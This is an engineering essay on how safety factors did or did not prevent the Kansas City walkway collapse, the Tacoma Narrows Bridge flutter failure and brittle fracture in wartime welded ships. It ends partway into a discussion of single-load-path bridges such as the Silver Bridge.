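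The engineers' sketch gave no load or strength for the connection, so the change did not contradict any figure the reviewers had. A reviewer would have had to calculate the forces from scratch to notice that the change doubled the load on the connection. Independent checking is meant to ensure that someone does this calculation, but it did not prevent the 2018 collapse of the Florida International University bridge. A grand jury found no crime in the Kansas City collapse, but an administrative judge found the engineer of record and the project manager guilty of gross negligence, and both lost their licences.

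### The original design was also unsafe

The original connection would also have violated the building code, though people often describe it as a safe design that became deadly when the fabricator changed the rods. The investigators estimated that the single-rod connection would have held about 20.5 kips, 2 kips more than the two-rod version, so the change slightly weakened the connection as well as doubling its load.

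| Kips per connection | Original rods | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength the code implied | 33.9 | 68 |
| Strength estimated from tests | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Largest load on 17 July 1981 | 11.5 | 21.4 |

The original connection had about 60 percent of the strength the code implied, and its actual safety factor was about 1.0 instead of 1.67. It would still have easily held the load on the night of the collapse. If it had been built, the weakest of the three walkways would have been the third-floor one, which served the ballroom and was slightly wider than the others. That walkway had single rods and was unaffected by the change, but its connections had only about 53 percent of the required strength. It would probably have collapsed under a crowd as heavy as the code allowed for.

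If somebody had instead properly designed the original connection to hold 33.9 kips, and the fabricator had then doubled its load without anyone noticing, the walkways would still have violated the code. But they would have survived that night, because 33.9 kips is well above 21.4, so the collapse required both errors.

In the rods, the safety factor did absorb a mistake. The code permitted only 21.3 kips on each upper rod, about half the 40.7 kips it required each to carry, and both versions of the design had this shortfall. But the permitted stress was 60 percent of the steel's yield stress, so a rod would not have begun to stretch permanently until about 35 kips. That reserve was enough for the load that night, and the upper rods were still hanging from the roof after the collapse.

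### A larger allowance for crowds

The building code already required the two walkways to be designed for a much heavier crowd than the one on them when they fell. The required crowd load was 194,000 pounds, or about 1,200 people at the investigators' average of 159 pounds each. At the worst connection, the load from the people on the walkways that night was about a tenth of the crowd load the code required.

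A higher factor on live load would have led the designers to use larger sections for the members they sized by calculation, such as the floor beams. It would not have enlarged the connections, because nobody had compared their strength with their load. The collapse might have happened sooner, because the larger sections would have weighed more. The steel in a typical span weighed about 2,400 pounds, and 25 percent more of it would have added about 0.6 kips to each fourth-floor connection, which could barely hold up the empty walkways.

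Extra steel might have helped by accident if the designers had also used channels with thicker webs in the box beams. The connections would have survived that night with only 15 to 20 percent more strength, but they needed more than three and a half times their actual strength to meet the code.

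## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge: strong against steady wind, unstable in moving air

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designers had made it strong enough to withstand the steady push of a far stronger wind, but their analysis did not include flutter, the oscillation that destroyed it. In flutter, a structure's own motion causes it to absorb energy from the wind, which makes the oscillation grow.

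### How deflection theory justified shallow girders

A suspension bridge hangs its deck from two main cables. A heavy truck pulls the cables down where it stands and makes them rise elsewhere, so a very flexible deck would ripple as traffic crossed. To limit this, builders run a stiffening truss or a girder of solid steel plate along each edge of the deck, which spreads the truck's weight over a long stretch of cable.

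Engineers at first sized these trusses by elastic theory, which assumes that the cable keeps its shape under load. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan worked out what happens when the cable moves. In his deflection theory, the bending moment in the girder (the leverage that tends to bend it) is

M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)v

Here M₀ is the moment that traffic would cause in the girder without the cable, and y is the cable's sag at that point. H is the horizontal pull in the cable from the dead load, h is the extra pull from traffic, and v is how far traffic pushes the cable down. Elastic theory leaves out the last term, (H + h)v, which is the amount by which the cable's movement reduces the moment in the girder.

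On a heavy bridge the horizontal cable tension H is large, so the cable resists any change of shape and the girder needs to add little stiffness. A flexible girder also allows a larger deflection v, which reduces the bending moment the girder must resist. Engineers could therefore make girders shallower without overstressing them. This reasoning was correct for traffic loads.

Leon Moisseiff, then an engineer for New York City, applied the theory to the Manhattan Bridge of 1909. According to *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* (Griggs, 2022), the Manhattan Bridge's trusses were 25 feet deep, compared with 40 feet on the Williamsburg Bridge, the last major bridge designed by elastic theory. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 had almost no stiffening and relied on its great weight instead.

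For Tacoma, the state engineer Clark Eldridge proposed a design with trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. The federal agency funding the project thought this too expensive, and the state hired Moisseiff, whose design cost $6.4 million. He replaced the trusses with plate girders 8 feet deep, on a main span of 2,800 feet with only 39 feet between the cables. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* gives the girder depth as 1/350 of the span, compared with 1/209 on the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge and 1/168 on the Golden Gate.

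Moisseiff also made the cables flatter than those of any other American suspension bridge, because a flatter cable needs more tension to hold up the same weight. Three engineers who reviewed the design in 1938 calculated that dead load caused about six sevenths of the stress in the cables, and they thought this made a deep truss unnecessary. But that fraction compares the bridge's weight with its traffic. A narrow two-lane bridge carries so little traffic that the fraction can be high even if the bridge is light, yet it faces the same wind as a wider bridge. *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018) puts the centre span's weight per foot at less than a third of the Golden Gate's.

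Moisseiff and his colleague Frederick Lienhard had already extended the theory to wind in 1933. In their analysis, according to a training course by Guyer, the cables absorbed up to half of the steady wind pressure on the deck. They assumed, according to the American Physical Society, that wind would push the deck only sideways, not up and down. The 1938 reviewers reasoned the same way and concluded that the only limit on how narrow a bridge could be was how much sideways movement drivers would tolerate. They had not had time to check the stresses but were fully confident in Moisseiff. A fourth reviewer recommended considering a wider deck, but the bridge authority kept the narrow one.

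### An eighth of the design pressure

Cheruku reports that the original bridge had a design wind of 120 miles per hour. The pressure available from moving air is

q = ½ρU²

where ρ is the density of the air and U is its speed. With U in miles per hour, this comes to about 0.00256U² pounds per square foot. The design wind therefore corresponds to about 37 pounds per square foot, and the wind of 42 miles per hour on the day of the collapse to about 4.5. The sideways force also depends on the deck's shape, but the shape is the same at both speeds and cancels out. The steady push on the bridge that morning was only about an eighth of the push from its design wind.

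The deck had moved up and down since construction, and drivers called the bridge Galloping Gertie. The size of the motion did not depend only on wind speed. Cheruku cites a recorded movement of 48 inches in a breeze of 3 to 4 miles per hour, while at other times the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35 miles per hour. Eldridge told a newspaper that the bouncing was harmless. He argued that the centre span could rise and fall by 10 feet or more with changes in temperature, so the design covered a four-foot bounce with "a large factor of safety". His argument was reasonable for bending, but it did not cover the possibility that another kind of motion could grow.

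The bridge authority asked Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to find a remedy. Crews added hydraulic buffers, ties between the cables and the deck at mid-span, and cables that anchored the side spans to the ground. The anchoring cables snapped in the first windstorm. Farquharson tested models in a wind tunnel and recommended rounded plates to streamline the girders. The authority approved the plates in early November, too late to install them before the bridge collapsed.

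On the morning of 7 November, Farquharson saw the deck moving up and down in waves at 38 cycles per minute. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* gives the total movement as 3 feet. Shortly after 10 o'clock, a cable band, the clamp connecting the mid-span ties to the north cable, slipped. Almost at once, the two halves of the span began twisting in opposite directions, with a still point at the centre, and the roadway tilted as far as 45 degrees each way.

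*The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) reports that Farquharson timed the deck's last twists with a stopwatch at 12 cycles per minute. Most people have seen the deck twist at 18 cycles per minute, because technicians transferred the silent film to video at the wrong speed. The deck withstood the twisting for about an hour. At 11:02 a 600-foot section fell, and most of the remaining centre span followed about six minutes later. The only death was that of a dog in an abandoned car.

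### Why the twisting grew

A simple equation for the twisting deck explains how a steady wind can produce a growing oscillation. Let θ be the deck's angle from level, θ′ the speed at which it twists and θ″ the rate at which that speed changes. Without wind,

Jθ″ + cθ′ + kθ = 0

where J is the deck's inertia against rotation, k is its stiffness against twisting, and c is its damping, the friction that turns motion into heat. If someone twists the deck and lets go, it swings back and forth by a little less each time.

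In wind, the twisting changes how air flows around the deck, and the altered flow pushes back on the deck. The course note MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* approximates this push with one term proportional to the angle and another proportional to the twisting speed. The angle term only slightly changed the frequency at Tacoma, so we can leave it out. The remaining term is Aθ′, where A depends on the wind speed and on the shape and width of the deck:

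Jθ″ + cθ′ + kθ = Aθ′

or, with the two speed terms together,

Jθ″ + (c − A)θ′ + kθ = 0

The energy of the twisting is E = ½Jθ′² + ½kθ². Multiplying the last equation by θ′ gives the rate at which this energy changes:

dE/dt = (A − c)θ′²

Since θ′² is never negative, the twisting grows only if A is larger than c. In a light wind A is negative, and the air helps damp the twisting. As the wind rises, A increases, and once it exceeds c the deck gains more energy from the air in each cycle than it loses to friction. The size of the twists then grows in proportion to e^((A − c)t/2J), even if the wind is steady. If each twist is 6.5 percent larger than the last, the motion doubles in 11 cycles, which takes less than a minute at 12 cycles per minute. Other effects eventually slow the growth, which is how the deck could twist for an hour before it broke.

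The condition A > c does not depend on the steel's strength. The damping is c = 2ζ√(Jk), where ζ, the damping ratio, measures how quickly a free oscillation dies away. The deck properties that matter are therefore its shape, width, inertia, stiffness against twisting and damping ratio. If Moisseiff had used steel twice as strong in the same dimensions, the deck would have taken longer to break, but the twisting would have started at the same wind speed, because stronger steel is no stiffer and no heavier. Stronger steel would also barely have helped a slender column at Quebec, because it is no stiffer.

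A higher safety factor on the wind load might have helped a little, because larger members would have changed J and k. But the extra steel would have gone where the deck resisted sideways bending, which was not necessarily where it resisted twisting.

The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate the collapse, and they reported their findings in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941). Their first conclusion, as reprinted in STRUCTURE magazine, was that the bridge was "well designed and built to resist safely all static forces" that designers usually considered. Their tenth was that the usual criteria for rigidity against static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces". They blamed the collapse on the bridge's extreme flexibility and its small capacity to absorb dynamic forces.

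### Vortices, flutter or the structure itself

Two days after the collapse the *New York Times* attributed it to resonance, and physics textbooks repeated this for decades. Resonance occurs when an outside force pushes at the structure's natural frequency, like a parent pushing a child on a swing. The usual candidate for the force is a train of vortices, the whirls of air that peel off alternately above and below a blunt object in a steady wind. Their frequency is

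f = S × U / d

where d is the height of the object and S is a number that depends on its shape. Cheruku uses 0.11 for S. With a wind of 42 miles per hour (about 62 feet per second) and girders 8 feet high, f is about 0.85 cycles per second, which most accounts round to 1. The deck twisted at 0.2 cycles per second, so the vortices came four or five times too fast to drive the twisting by simple resonance.

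Vortices explain the earlier bouncing fairly well. When they form at close to one of a bridge's natural frequencies, the bridge's motion can synchronise them with it, which engineers call lock-in. In *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2022) simulated air flowing past the whole centre span, starting with the deck at rest. In the simulation, lock-in produced vertical waves like those witnesses recorded. These waves stopped growing, and then a twisting motion appeared at close to the observed frequency and grew exponentially.

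*Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (Billah and Scanlan, 1991) argued that the twisting was flutter. *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan, 2002) summarises this view. The deck's cross-section was a squat H, a shape that readily creates a vortex at its windward edge, and the deck had little stiffness against twisting. The best evidence for flutter comes from wind-tunnel tests described in the 1941 report. *Tacoma Bridge Failure* (Green and Unruh) points out that these tests measured the wind's effect on damping, which changed sign at a critical speed, as the flutter equation requires.

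Billah and Scanlan did not fully explain where the energy came from. A. Larsen, in work that Green and Unruh discuss, proposed that the twisting creates vortices of its own. Each time the deck passes through level, a vortex forms at the windward edge and drifts across at about a quarter of the wind speed, sucking the surface towards it. If it takes exactly one cycle to cross, its pulls with and against the motion cancel. If it crosses faster, it adds energy. Crossing a deck of width B takes 4B/U, so the critical wind speed is

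U = 4fB

where f is now the frequency of the twisting. For a deck 39 feet wide twisting at 0.2 cycles per second, this is about 31 feet per second, or 21 miles per hour. Song and colleagues found a multiplier between 3.56 and 4, close to Larsen's. MIT OpenCourseWare puts the critical speed at around 40 miles per hour, but only because the bridge began to twist in a wind of about that speed. Green and Unruh found that Larsen's model gets the growth wrong in strong winds, so its details are less secure than its critical speed.

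On these figures, the design wind speed was almost three times the wind speed on 7 November, while the critical speed for flutter was only about half the wind speed that day. The ratio was smallest for flutter, which was missing from the design calculations.

But the bridge had stood in winds stronger than the critical speed of 21 miles per hour without twisting like this, so something must have prevented the slow twist. The federal board thought that the slipping cable band probably set it off. This is plausible because the mid-span ties held the deck and cables together at the point where they must slide past each other for this kind of twist to occur.

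Arioli and Gazzola (2015), in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges*, instead look for the trigger in the structure. The cables do not resist movement in exact proportion to its size, so a large vertical oscillation can pass energy into a twist. In their model, which had Tacoma's dimensions but no wind or damping, each pattern of vertical waves became unstable above a certain size. This would explain the sudden change, and why larger bounces in other patterns had done no harm.

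The model's thresholds do not fit the size of the bridge's movements well. For the two wave patterns closest to those seen that morning, the thresholds are total movements of 3.3 and 3.8 metres. Arioli and Gazzola say this agrees with the film and the 1941 report, but Farquharson's 3 feet is 0.9 metres, about a quarter of either threshold. Green and Unruh had also objected to earlier models of this kind because all suspension bridges are nonlinear, yet others stay stable in stronger winds.

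Song and colleagues combined a later version of Arioli and Gazzola's structural equations with a simulated wind, and the twist appeared even though no cable band slipped. Their simulation left out structural damping and used air far more viscous than real air to make the computation manageable, so it does not prove that the slip was irrelevant. Researchers still dispute what started the twist, but there is much less doubt that energy from the wind sustained it, because a structure cannot keep twisting violently for an hour on energy stored in its earlier bouncing. The twist's frequency did not match that of the shed vortices, which rules out simple resonance between them.

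### A danger that engineers had known and forgotten

Wind had destroyed suspension bridges before Tacoma Narrows. Arioli and Gazzola list the Brighton Chain Pier in 1836 and the Wheeling bridge over the Ohio River in 1854. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* adds the Niagara-Clifton Bridge in 1889. John Roebling had designed the Brooklyn Bridge to be stable in wind, but by the 1930s leading designers attributed the early failures to heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, J. K. Finch of Columbia University published a history of the wind failures and wrote that engineers had simply forgotten them.

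The federal board gave a slightly different explanation, which was that engineers had not realised the forces that destroyed short, light bridges could affect one as large as Tacoma. The two accounts are compatible, since a designer who thinks a danger affects only small, crude bridges has little reason to remember it.

Deep trusses had also made the danger of wind easier to forget. Designers who used elastic theory put in more steel than traffic required, and much of it happened to stiffen the deck against wind. Deflection theory correctly showed that this steel was unnecessary for traffic, and Moisseiff left it out. The same pattern recurs in other types of bridge. WSDOT reports that engineers who have studied Eldridge's design, with its 25-foot trusses, believe it would still be standing. Spare material can therefore protect against an unforeseen failure mode, but at Tacoma the protection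 would have come from stiffness and an open shape, which a safety factor on strength does not measure.

Aircraft engineers already understood flutter. Scanlan recalls that wings and tails fluttered on First World War aircraft, and that researchers had a firm mathematical theory of flutter for thin wings by the mid to late 1930s. A bridge deck is too blunt for the wing formulas to apply directly, but an aircraft engineer reviewing the design might have asked for a wind-tunnel test.

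### Wind-tunnel testing

Engineers usually mount a short, rigid model of the deck on springs in a wind tunnel, set it moving and measure how quickly the motion dies away or grows at different wind speeds. In the notation above, this measures A directly. Scanlan and his student Tomko turned the method into a standard set of measurements in 1971. Engineers combine these measurements with the bridge's natural frequencies, often dozens of them, to calculate the wind speed at which the whole bridge would flutter.

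The replacement bridge at Tacoma opened in 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck, and gratings in the roadway that let air through. According to WSDOT, the United States now requires wind-tunnel tests of the preliminary design for any bridge built with federal money. Scanlan wrote in 2002 that he knew of no comparable collapse since 1940.

The tests also exposed weaknesses in existing bridges. In the 1950s a model of the Golden Gate Bridge twisted strongly in a wind tunnel. Scanlan considered the real bridge only marginally stable even after engineers added bracing around 1955. He also warned that small models cannot reproduce every feature of full-scale airflow, and that engineers had mostly not verified the usual assumption that these differences do not matter for sharp-edged decks.

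Wind tunnel tests might have prevented the 1940 collapse if the designers had used them before construction, but Farquharson's tests came only after the bridge had begun to move. These tests also detect only motion caused by wind. London's Millennium footbridge closed soon after it opened in 2000 because, as Green and Unruh note, feedback between the bridge and the people walking across it made it sway.

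## Welded wartime ships: brittle fracture at low stress

On 16 January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* broke in two at a dock in Portland, Oregon, in calm water, a few days after finishing its sea trials. *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding research organisation TWI, gives the calculated stress in the deck as 68 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²). Ship steel was usually required to withstand at least 200 N/mm² before yielding, so the deck had a safety factor of about 3 against yielding. It failed by cracking, and the acceptance tests for the steel did not measure resistance to cracking.

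The air temperature was about −3°C. The crack ran through the deck, the sides and the lengthwise internal walls, and only the bottom plating held. The bow and stern were carrying ballast, according to *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008), a summary of a chapter in Peter Elphick's book *Liberty*. Extra weight at the ends of a floating hull bends it like a beam propped up in the middle, which stretches the deck. When the deck gave way, the ends dropped and the middle rose out of the water.

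The *Schenectady* was part of an American emergency building programme. According to UNC Charlotte, American yards built 71 merchant ships between 1930 and 1937, and 5,777 between 1939 and 1945. The largest group was cargo vessels called Liberty ships. The *Schenectady* was a T2 tanker, although some accounts call it a Liberty ship. To build so quickly, the yards welded most of the steel plates instead of riveting them.

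### How many ships broke

In March 1943 a sister ship, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two at the entrance to New York harbour in moderate seas. The US Coast Guard then asked for a Board of Investigation, which published its final report in 1946. The Board considered 4,694 welded merchant ships and found that 970 of them, about one in five, had fractures, most of them minor.

| What the figure counts | Number |
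|---|---|
| Welded merchant ships considered | 4,694 |
| Ships with fractures | 970 |
| Reported incidents | 1,441 |
| Incidents in the most serious class | 132 |
| Ships whose main deck or bottom broke right across | 25 |
| Ships lost | 8 |
| Deaths | 26 |

The number of incidents comes from Kobayashi's *Brittle fracture of Liberty Ships*. It is consistent with Williams and Ellinger's *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (1949), which gives 132 major incidents and more than 1,300 lesser ones. The last three figures are the Board's, as quoted in Cushing's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (2016).

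Other published counts differ mostly because they measure different things. UNC Charlotte gives 127 ships with a fracture in the most serious class, which is compatible with 132 incidents if a few ships had more than one. *WWII Welded Merchant Vessel Structural Failures (Fleet-Wide)* lists 24 complete fractures, but it counts only deck fractures. Williams and Ellinger count at least 15 ships that broke in two or were lost, but their period runs to June 1947, more than a year longer than the Board's.

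According to Kobayashi, 1,031 of the 1,441 incidents, or about 72 percent, involved Liberty ships, although these made up only a little over half of the fleet. *Revisiting (Some of) the Lasting Impacts of the Liberty Ships*, by Harris, Grogg and colleagues, reports that three of them broke in half. Kobayashi also repeats a claim that 1,289 Liberty ships were damaged and that 233 of these sank or were seriously damaged. That claim cannot refer to the same records, because the Board found fractures in only 970 ships of all types. Kobayashi also states that more than 200 Liberty ships sank or were beyond repair. If that figure refers to fractures, it is much too high, since the Board counted eight losses.

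### Steel that turns brittle in the cold

Warm ship steel stretches and thins before it breaks, which takes a lot of energy. In the cold, the same steel can split with almost no stretching. This change, called the ductile-to-brittle transition, happens over a range of temperatures that differs from one batch of steel to another.

Engineers usually find this range with the Charpy test. A technician cuts a V-shaped notch in a small steel bar, cools or heats the bar to a chosen temperature and breaks it with a swinging pendulum. The more energy the bar absorbs, the lower the pendulum rises afterwards. The notch and the sudden blow both make brittle fracture more likely. Shipyards relied on a tensile test, which pulled a smooth bar slowly until it broke. Under those conditions, even steel prone to brittle fracture usually stretches well.

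The Coast Guard sent pieces of fractured ships to the National Bureau of Standards, where Williams and Ellinger tested plates from 48 ships. Ridges on the broken edges pointed back towards the start of each crack, so the two could tell which plates it had started and stopped in. Among plates at least ¾ inch thick, those where a crack had started absorbed an average of 7.0 foot-pounds of energy when tested at the temperature of the accident, and those where a crack had stopped absorbed 11.0. Among thinner plates, the averages were 5.9 and 12.2.

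A plate's transition temperature was defined as the temperature at which a test bar absorbed 15 foot-pounds. Among plates where a crack had started in normal service, the lowest transition temperature was 69°F (21°C). Most of the fractures occurred between 30 and 40°F, and none was known to have started above 56°F. These plates were therefore brittle in the conditions in which the ships operated.

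The groups were small, with eight or nine plates in each average, and their results overlapped. Nobody knew the forces on each plate when it broke. But one ship allowed a more direct comparison. A crack began in a faulty weld between two plates, turned into one of them and ran alongside the joint. At the temperature of the accident, the cracked plate absorbed 13.0 foot-pounds, compared with 25.4 for its undamaged neighbour.

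The tests showed no clear relation between a plate's tensile strength and where cracks started. Williams and Ellinger concluded that the fractured plates would probably have passed the acceptance tests in force when the yards bought them. A stricter limit on tensile strength would not have removed the dangerous plates.

In Britain, the Cambridge metallurgist Constance Tipper led a parallel investigation for the Admiralty Ship Welding Committee. Researchers had noticed that steel with more manganese relative to carbon tended to be less brittle, and Sinclair reports that British steel had a higher ratio than American steel. Tipper showed that a high ratio was not enough, because coarse grains could make a plate brittle even if its chemistry was good. The American results support her. A minimum ratio of 1.8 would have rejected 24 of the 36 plates with the highest transition temperatures, but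 also 12 of the 36 with the lowest.

### Notches, welds and a hull without seams

Even in brittle steel, a crack has to start somewhere. Every fracture that Williams and Ellinger traced had started at a notch, by which they meant any abrupt change in the structure's shape or flaw in a weld. Force passing through a deck has to go around an opening such as a cargo hatch. If the opening has square corners, the force concentrates there and raises the stress well above the deck's average.

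Several cracks began at tiny notches where a welder had briefly touched the electrode to the plate and left a small crater or a drop of metal. Cutting plates with a flame made the steel near the edge more brittle, reducing the energy it absorbed by up to 48 percent. Bending also made steel more brittle. Stretching one steel by only 2 percent and then heating it mildly raised its transition temperature from 66 to 112°F.

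UNC Charlotte reports that the Board attributed 25 percent of 2,504 fractures to poor workmanship, 20 percent to poor workmanship combined with poor design, and 55 percent to design alone. Harris and colleagues mainly blame the steel. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the percentages describe how the notches arose, and the Board itself blamed both notches and notch-sensitive steel. A notch might have done no harm in tough steel, and brittle steel might have lasted for years without a serious notch.

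Once a crack had started, it had a continuous path through the welded hull, because welding fuses the plates together. In a riveted hull the plates overlap but remain separate, so a crack that reaches the edge of one plate has to start again in the next. TWI notes that the *Schenectady*'s steel was of a quality known to be acceptable for riveted ships. That experience was a poor guide to welded ships, because riveted seams had limited the damage that brittle steel could do.

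The Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore riveted the lengthwise seams of its Liberty ships, and according to Sinclair these ships cracked much less often. Better steel might explain some of the difference, since some people suspected that Bethlehem, which also made steel, kept its best plates for its own yard. In a more careful comparison, British engineers measured stresses in two sister ships, one welded and one riveted. They found little difference, so riveting probably helped by stopping cracks rather than by reducing stress.

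### The length at which a crack runs

The British engineer A. A. Griffith had explained in 1920 why a crack can stay still for years and then suddenly run. Consider a wide plate under a stress σ, with a crack of length 2a running across the direction of the pull. The stretched plate stores energy, like a spring. The crack lets the metal on either side of it relax, which for each unit of thickness releases

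πσ²a²/E

where E is the stiffness of the material. Lengthening the crack also uses energy. If each unit of new crack area uses G, the whole crack uses 2aG. The energy used grows in proportion to the crack's length, but the energy released grows with the square of its length. A short crack therefore stays still, while a long one can release enough energy to keep growing. The change comes when a little extra length releases exactly as much energy as it uses:

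2πσ²a/E = 2G, or σ√(πa) = √(EG)

Griffith worked with glass, in which G is mostly the energy needed to create new surfaces. Steel also deforms permanently near the tip of a crack, which uses much more energy, so engineers have to measure its resistance. G. R. Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory put the result in a form that designers could use. He described the severity of the stress around the crack tip by the stress intensity

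K = Yσ√(πa)

where Y depends on the shape of the crack and the part, and is 1 for this wide plate. The crack runs when K reaches a critical value K_c, the material's fracture toughness.

The Charpy results give a rough value of K_c for the wartime steel. The thicker plates in which cracks had started absorbed an average of 7.0 foot-pounds, or 9.5 joules. One common rule of thumb multiplies the square root of the energy in joules by 14.6, which gives a toughness of about 45 MPa√m (1 MPa is the same as 1 N/mm²). Setting K equal to K_c with Y = 1 gives the critical length:

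2a = (2/π) × (K_c/σ)²

| Stress (N/mm²) | Critical crack length (cm) |
|---|---|
| 68 | 28 |
| 102 | 12 |
| 204 | 3.1 |

These lengths are approximate. Other conversion rules give a toughness nearer 37, which would make each length about a third shorter. At 204 N/mm² the steel might also begin to yield, and the formula does not account for yielding.

At the *Schenectady*'s calculated deck stress, a crack in plain plate would have needed to be about 28 centimetres long to run. But the fracture began at a defective weld, where a design detail concentrated the stress. If the stress there was three times the average, a crack of about 3 centimetres would have been enough. Once the crack had grown to 28 centimetres, the ordinary deck stress could have kept it going.

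### What a larger safety factor would have done

Halving the stress makes the critical crack four times as long, as the table shows for 204 and 102 N/mm². Extra steel therefore gives some protection against fracture, even if nobody considered fracture in the design. Doubling the thickness of the *Schenectady*'s deck would have halved the stress and raised the critical length from 28 centimetres to more than a metre, if the toughness stayed the same.

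The thicker plate might have been less tough, since Williams and Ellinger found that thick plates were generally more brittle than thin ones of similar composition and strength. If it had only half the toughness, the critical crack length would have been 28 centimetres again. Stronger steel of the same thickness would have raised the safety factor against yielding, but it would not have lowered the stress and might not have improved the toughness. A designer who used the extra strength to make the plates thinner would have made fracture more likely.

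A safety factor based on yield strength cannot show whether a particular crack is safe, because it does not account for the crack's length or the steel's toughness. At a stress of 68 N/mm², a deck with a 50-centimetre crack has about 3 times the strength it needs to resist yielding, but only about 0.75 times the strength it needs to resist fracture. Other steel parts, including the eyebars of bridges, have the same problem.

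This also helps reconcile two descriptions of the ships. The Board concluded that their overall strength was satisfactory and that the usual method of calculating hull stress was valid. *Brittle Structural Failures With Emphasis on Welded Ships* (Almen, 1953) states that welding had reduced the designers' ample safety factor to less than one. The hull could be strong enough as a beam even when a crack in it had reached its critical length.

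Almen, an engineer at General Motors, disputed the Board's conclusion that stresses left by welding did not contribute materially to the failures. The cold metal around a weld keeps it from shrinking freely as it cools, which leaves the weld in tension even when the ship carries no load. Almen cited measurements showing that this tension could be as high as the yield stress. He argued that ordinary laboratory tests could not detect its effect because the metal stretched enough during the test to remove it.

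His criticism of the tests is reasonable, but the evidence that stress from welding caused most of the fractures is weak. Such stress could explain how a small crack began to run in a lightly loaded deck, but so could square corners. Most of the fractures that Williams and Ellinger examined began at structural notches where welding was not the main factor, and Almen's own experiments were on objects such as brass cups and magnesium strips. Stress from welding probably mattered at some defective welds, perhaps including the *Schenectady*'s.

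### Rounded corners and riveted straps

The National Bureau of Standards recommended in May 1943 that builders replace sharp angles with curves and improve their welding. In August it suggested adding barriers to stop cracks. Shipyards rounded the corners of hatches and cut long slots in the plating, which they covered with riveted steel straps. A crack that reached a slot stopped because the metal ended there. Sinclair reports that yards added these crack arresters to about 1,000 finished Liberty ships, as well as to new ones.

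The arresters worked without a full explanation of the fractures. By Sinclair's account, no researcher reproduced the cracking in a laboratory until some time in 1944. Williams and Ellinger thought the arresters' success showed why the cracks had spread. They reasoned that a slot helped by interrupting the metal through which the crack was moving, and that it would not have helped if each plate had broken because the loss of its neighbour overloaded it.

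UNC Charlotte reports that no ship with the anti-fracture devices failed through the end of the war. Williams and Ellinger more cautiously call the arresters very effective in limiting the spread of cracks. According to Sinclair, the most serious incidents peaked at 20 in January 1944, and incidents of all kinds at 138 that March. The Board later credited the decline to combined changes in existing ships, new designs and shipyard practice. The authorities also changed the instructions for loading ballast, so the figures cannot show how much each measure contributed.

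These measures left the brittle steel in place. In December 1948 the tanker *Capitan* broke in two in rough seas after the air temperature fell 35°F in twelve hours. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the break to small cracks beside welds, which had probably formed when the ship bumped against a dock or something similar. The Ship Structure Committee, a group of American government agencies and the American Bureau of Shipping, wrote in a covering letter that the plates met the standards for strength and ductility. The committee called riveted barriers "only a defensive solution", but knew of no other remedy for existing ships. Two more T2 tankers, the *Pendleton* and the *Fort Mercer*, broke in two off Cape Cod on the same day in February 1952.

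The remedy for new ships was to require tougher steel. By the early 1950s engineers were using the temperature at which steel absorbed 15 foot-pounds in the Charpy test as a guide to when brittle fracture could start. TWI notes that this threshold did not suit every steel, because steels with different alloys, grain sizes or heat treatments needed to absorb more energy to be safe. The Naval Research Laboratory developed a test closer to the conditions in a ship, in which a weight falls on a plate with a brittle, notched weld on its surface. One wartime tanker had broken in two when the air was at −1.5°C, and its steel broke in this test at temperatures up to about 10°C.

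### The growth of fracture mechanics

Kobayashi writes that the ship failures marked the birth of fracture mechanics, the theory of when cracks grow, but adds that people usually trace the field to Griffith and that it probably began with Charpy's work in 1912. The designers of the Liberty ships probably did not know about the ductile-to-brittle transition, but Harris and colleagues' statement that engineers were unaware of it is too broad. The Charpy test was already decades old. The National Bureau of Standards had produced the same kind of fracture years earlier while investigating a broken aircraft part, and the welded Hasselt bridge in Belgium had failed by brittle fracture in 1938. As with flutter at Tacoma Narrows, some specialists already knew about the danger, but the structure's designers did not check for it.

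The ships gave researchers hundreds of fractures to study and a strong reason to fund the work. Irwin invited Tipper to work at the Naval Research Laboratory for periods, which connected British research on steel with American research on cracks. Engineers could then use Irwin's stress intensity to compare a crack of known size with a measured toughness. They could not do this with Charpy energy alone, because it describes how a small bar breaks and cannot be used directly in calculations for a larger structure.

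Kobayashi reports that brittle fractures are now rare. But the calculation still depends on finding the crack, knowing the stress around it and measuring the right steel at the right temperature. The Ship Structure Committee's *Ship Fracture Mechanisms Investigation* (1990) still described careful observation of structural failures as essential to learning how to control fractures in ships.

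## Bridges that depended on a single part: from the Silver Bridge to the Morandi Bridge

On 15 December 1967 a crack about an eighth of an inch deep broke a steel bar in the Silver Bridge, which carried a highway over the Ohio River between West Virginia and Ohio. The three main spans and both towers fell within about a minute, because nothing else could hold the bridge up once the bar broke. Most of the cracked wartime ships had survived far longer cracks because the rest of the plating still held the hull together.

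### Load paths

A load path is the series of parts through which a load reaches the ground. On an ordinary bridge, a truck's weight passes from the deck to the beams, then to the main girders, the piers and the foundations. If neighbouring girders can carry the load of a broken one, the bridge has a second path at that point. A nonredundant member is a part whose failure would probably bring down the structure because no other path can carry its load. For steel parts in tension, the older American term is fracture-critical member.

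Suppose a structure has N parts and falls if any one of them fails. Each part has a chance p of failing during the structure's life, and the failures are independent. A given part survives with chance 1 − p, and all of them survive with chance (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − p)^N

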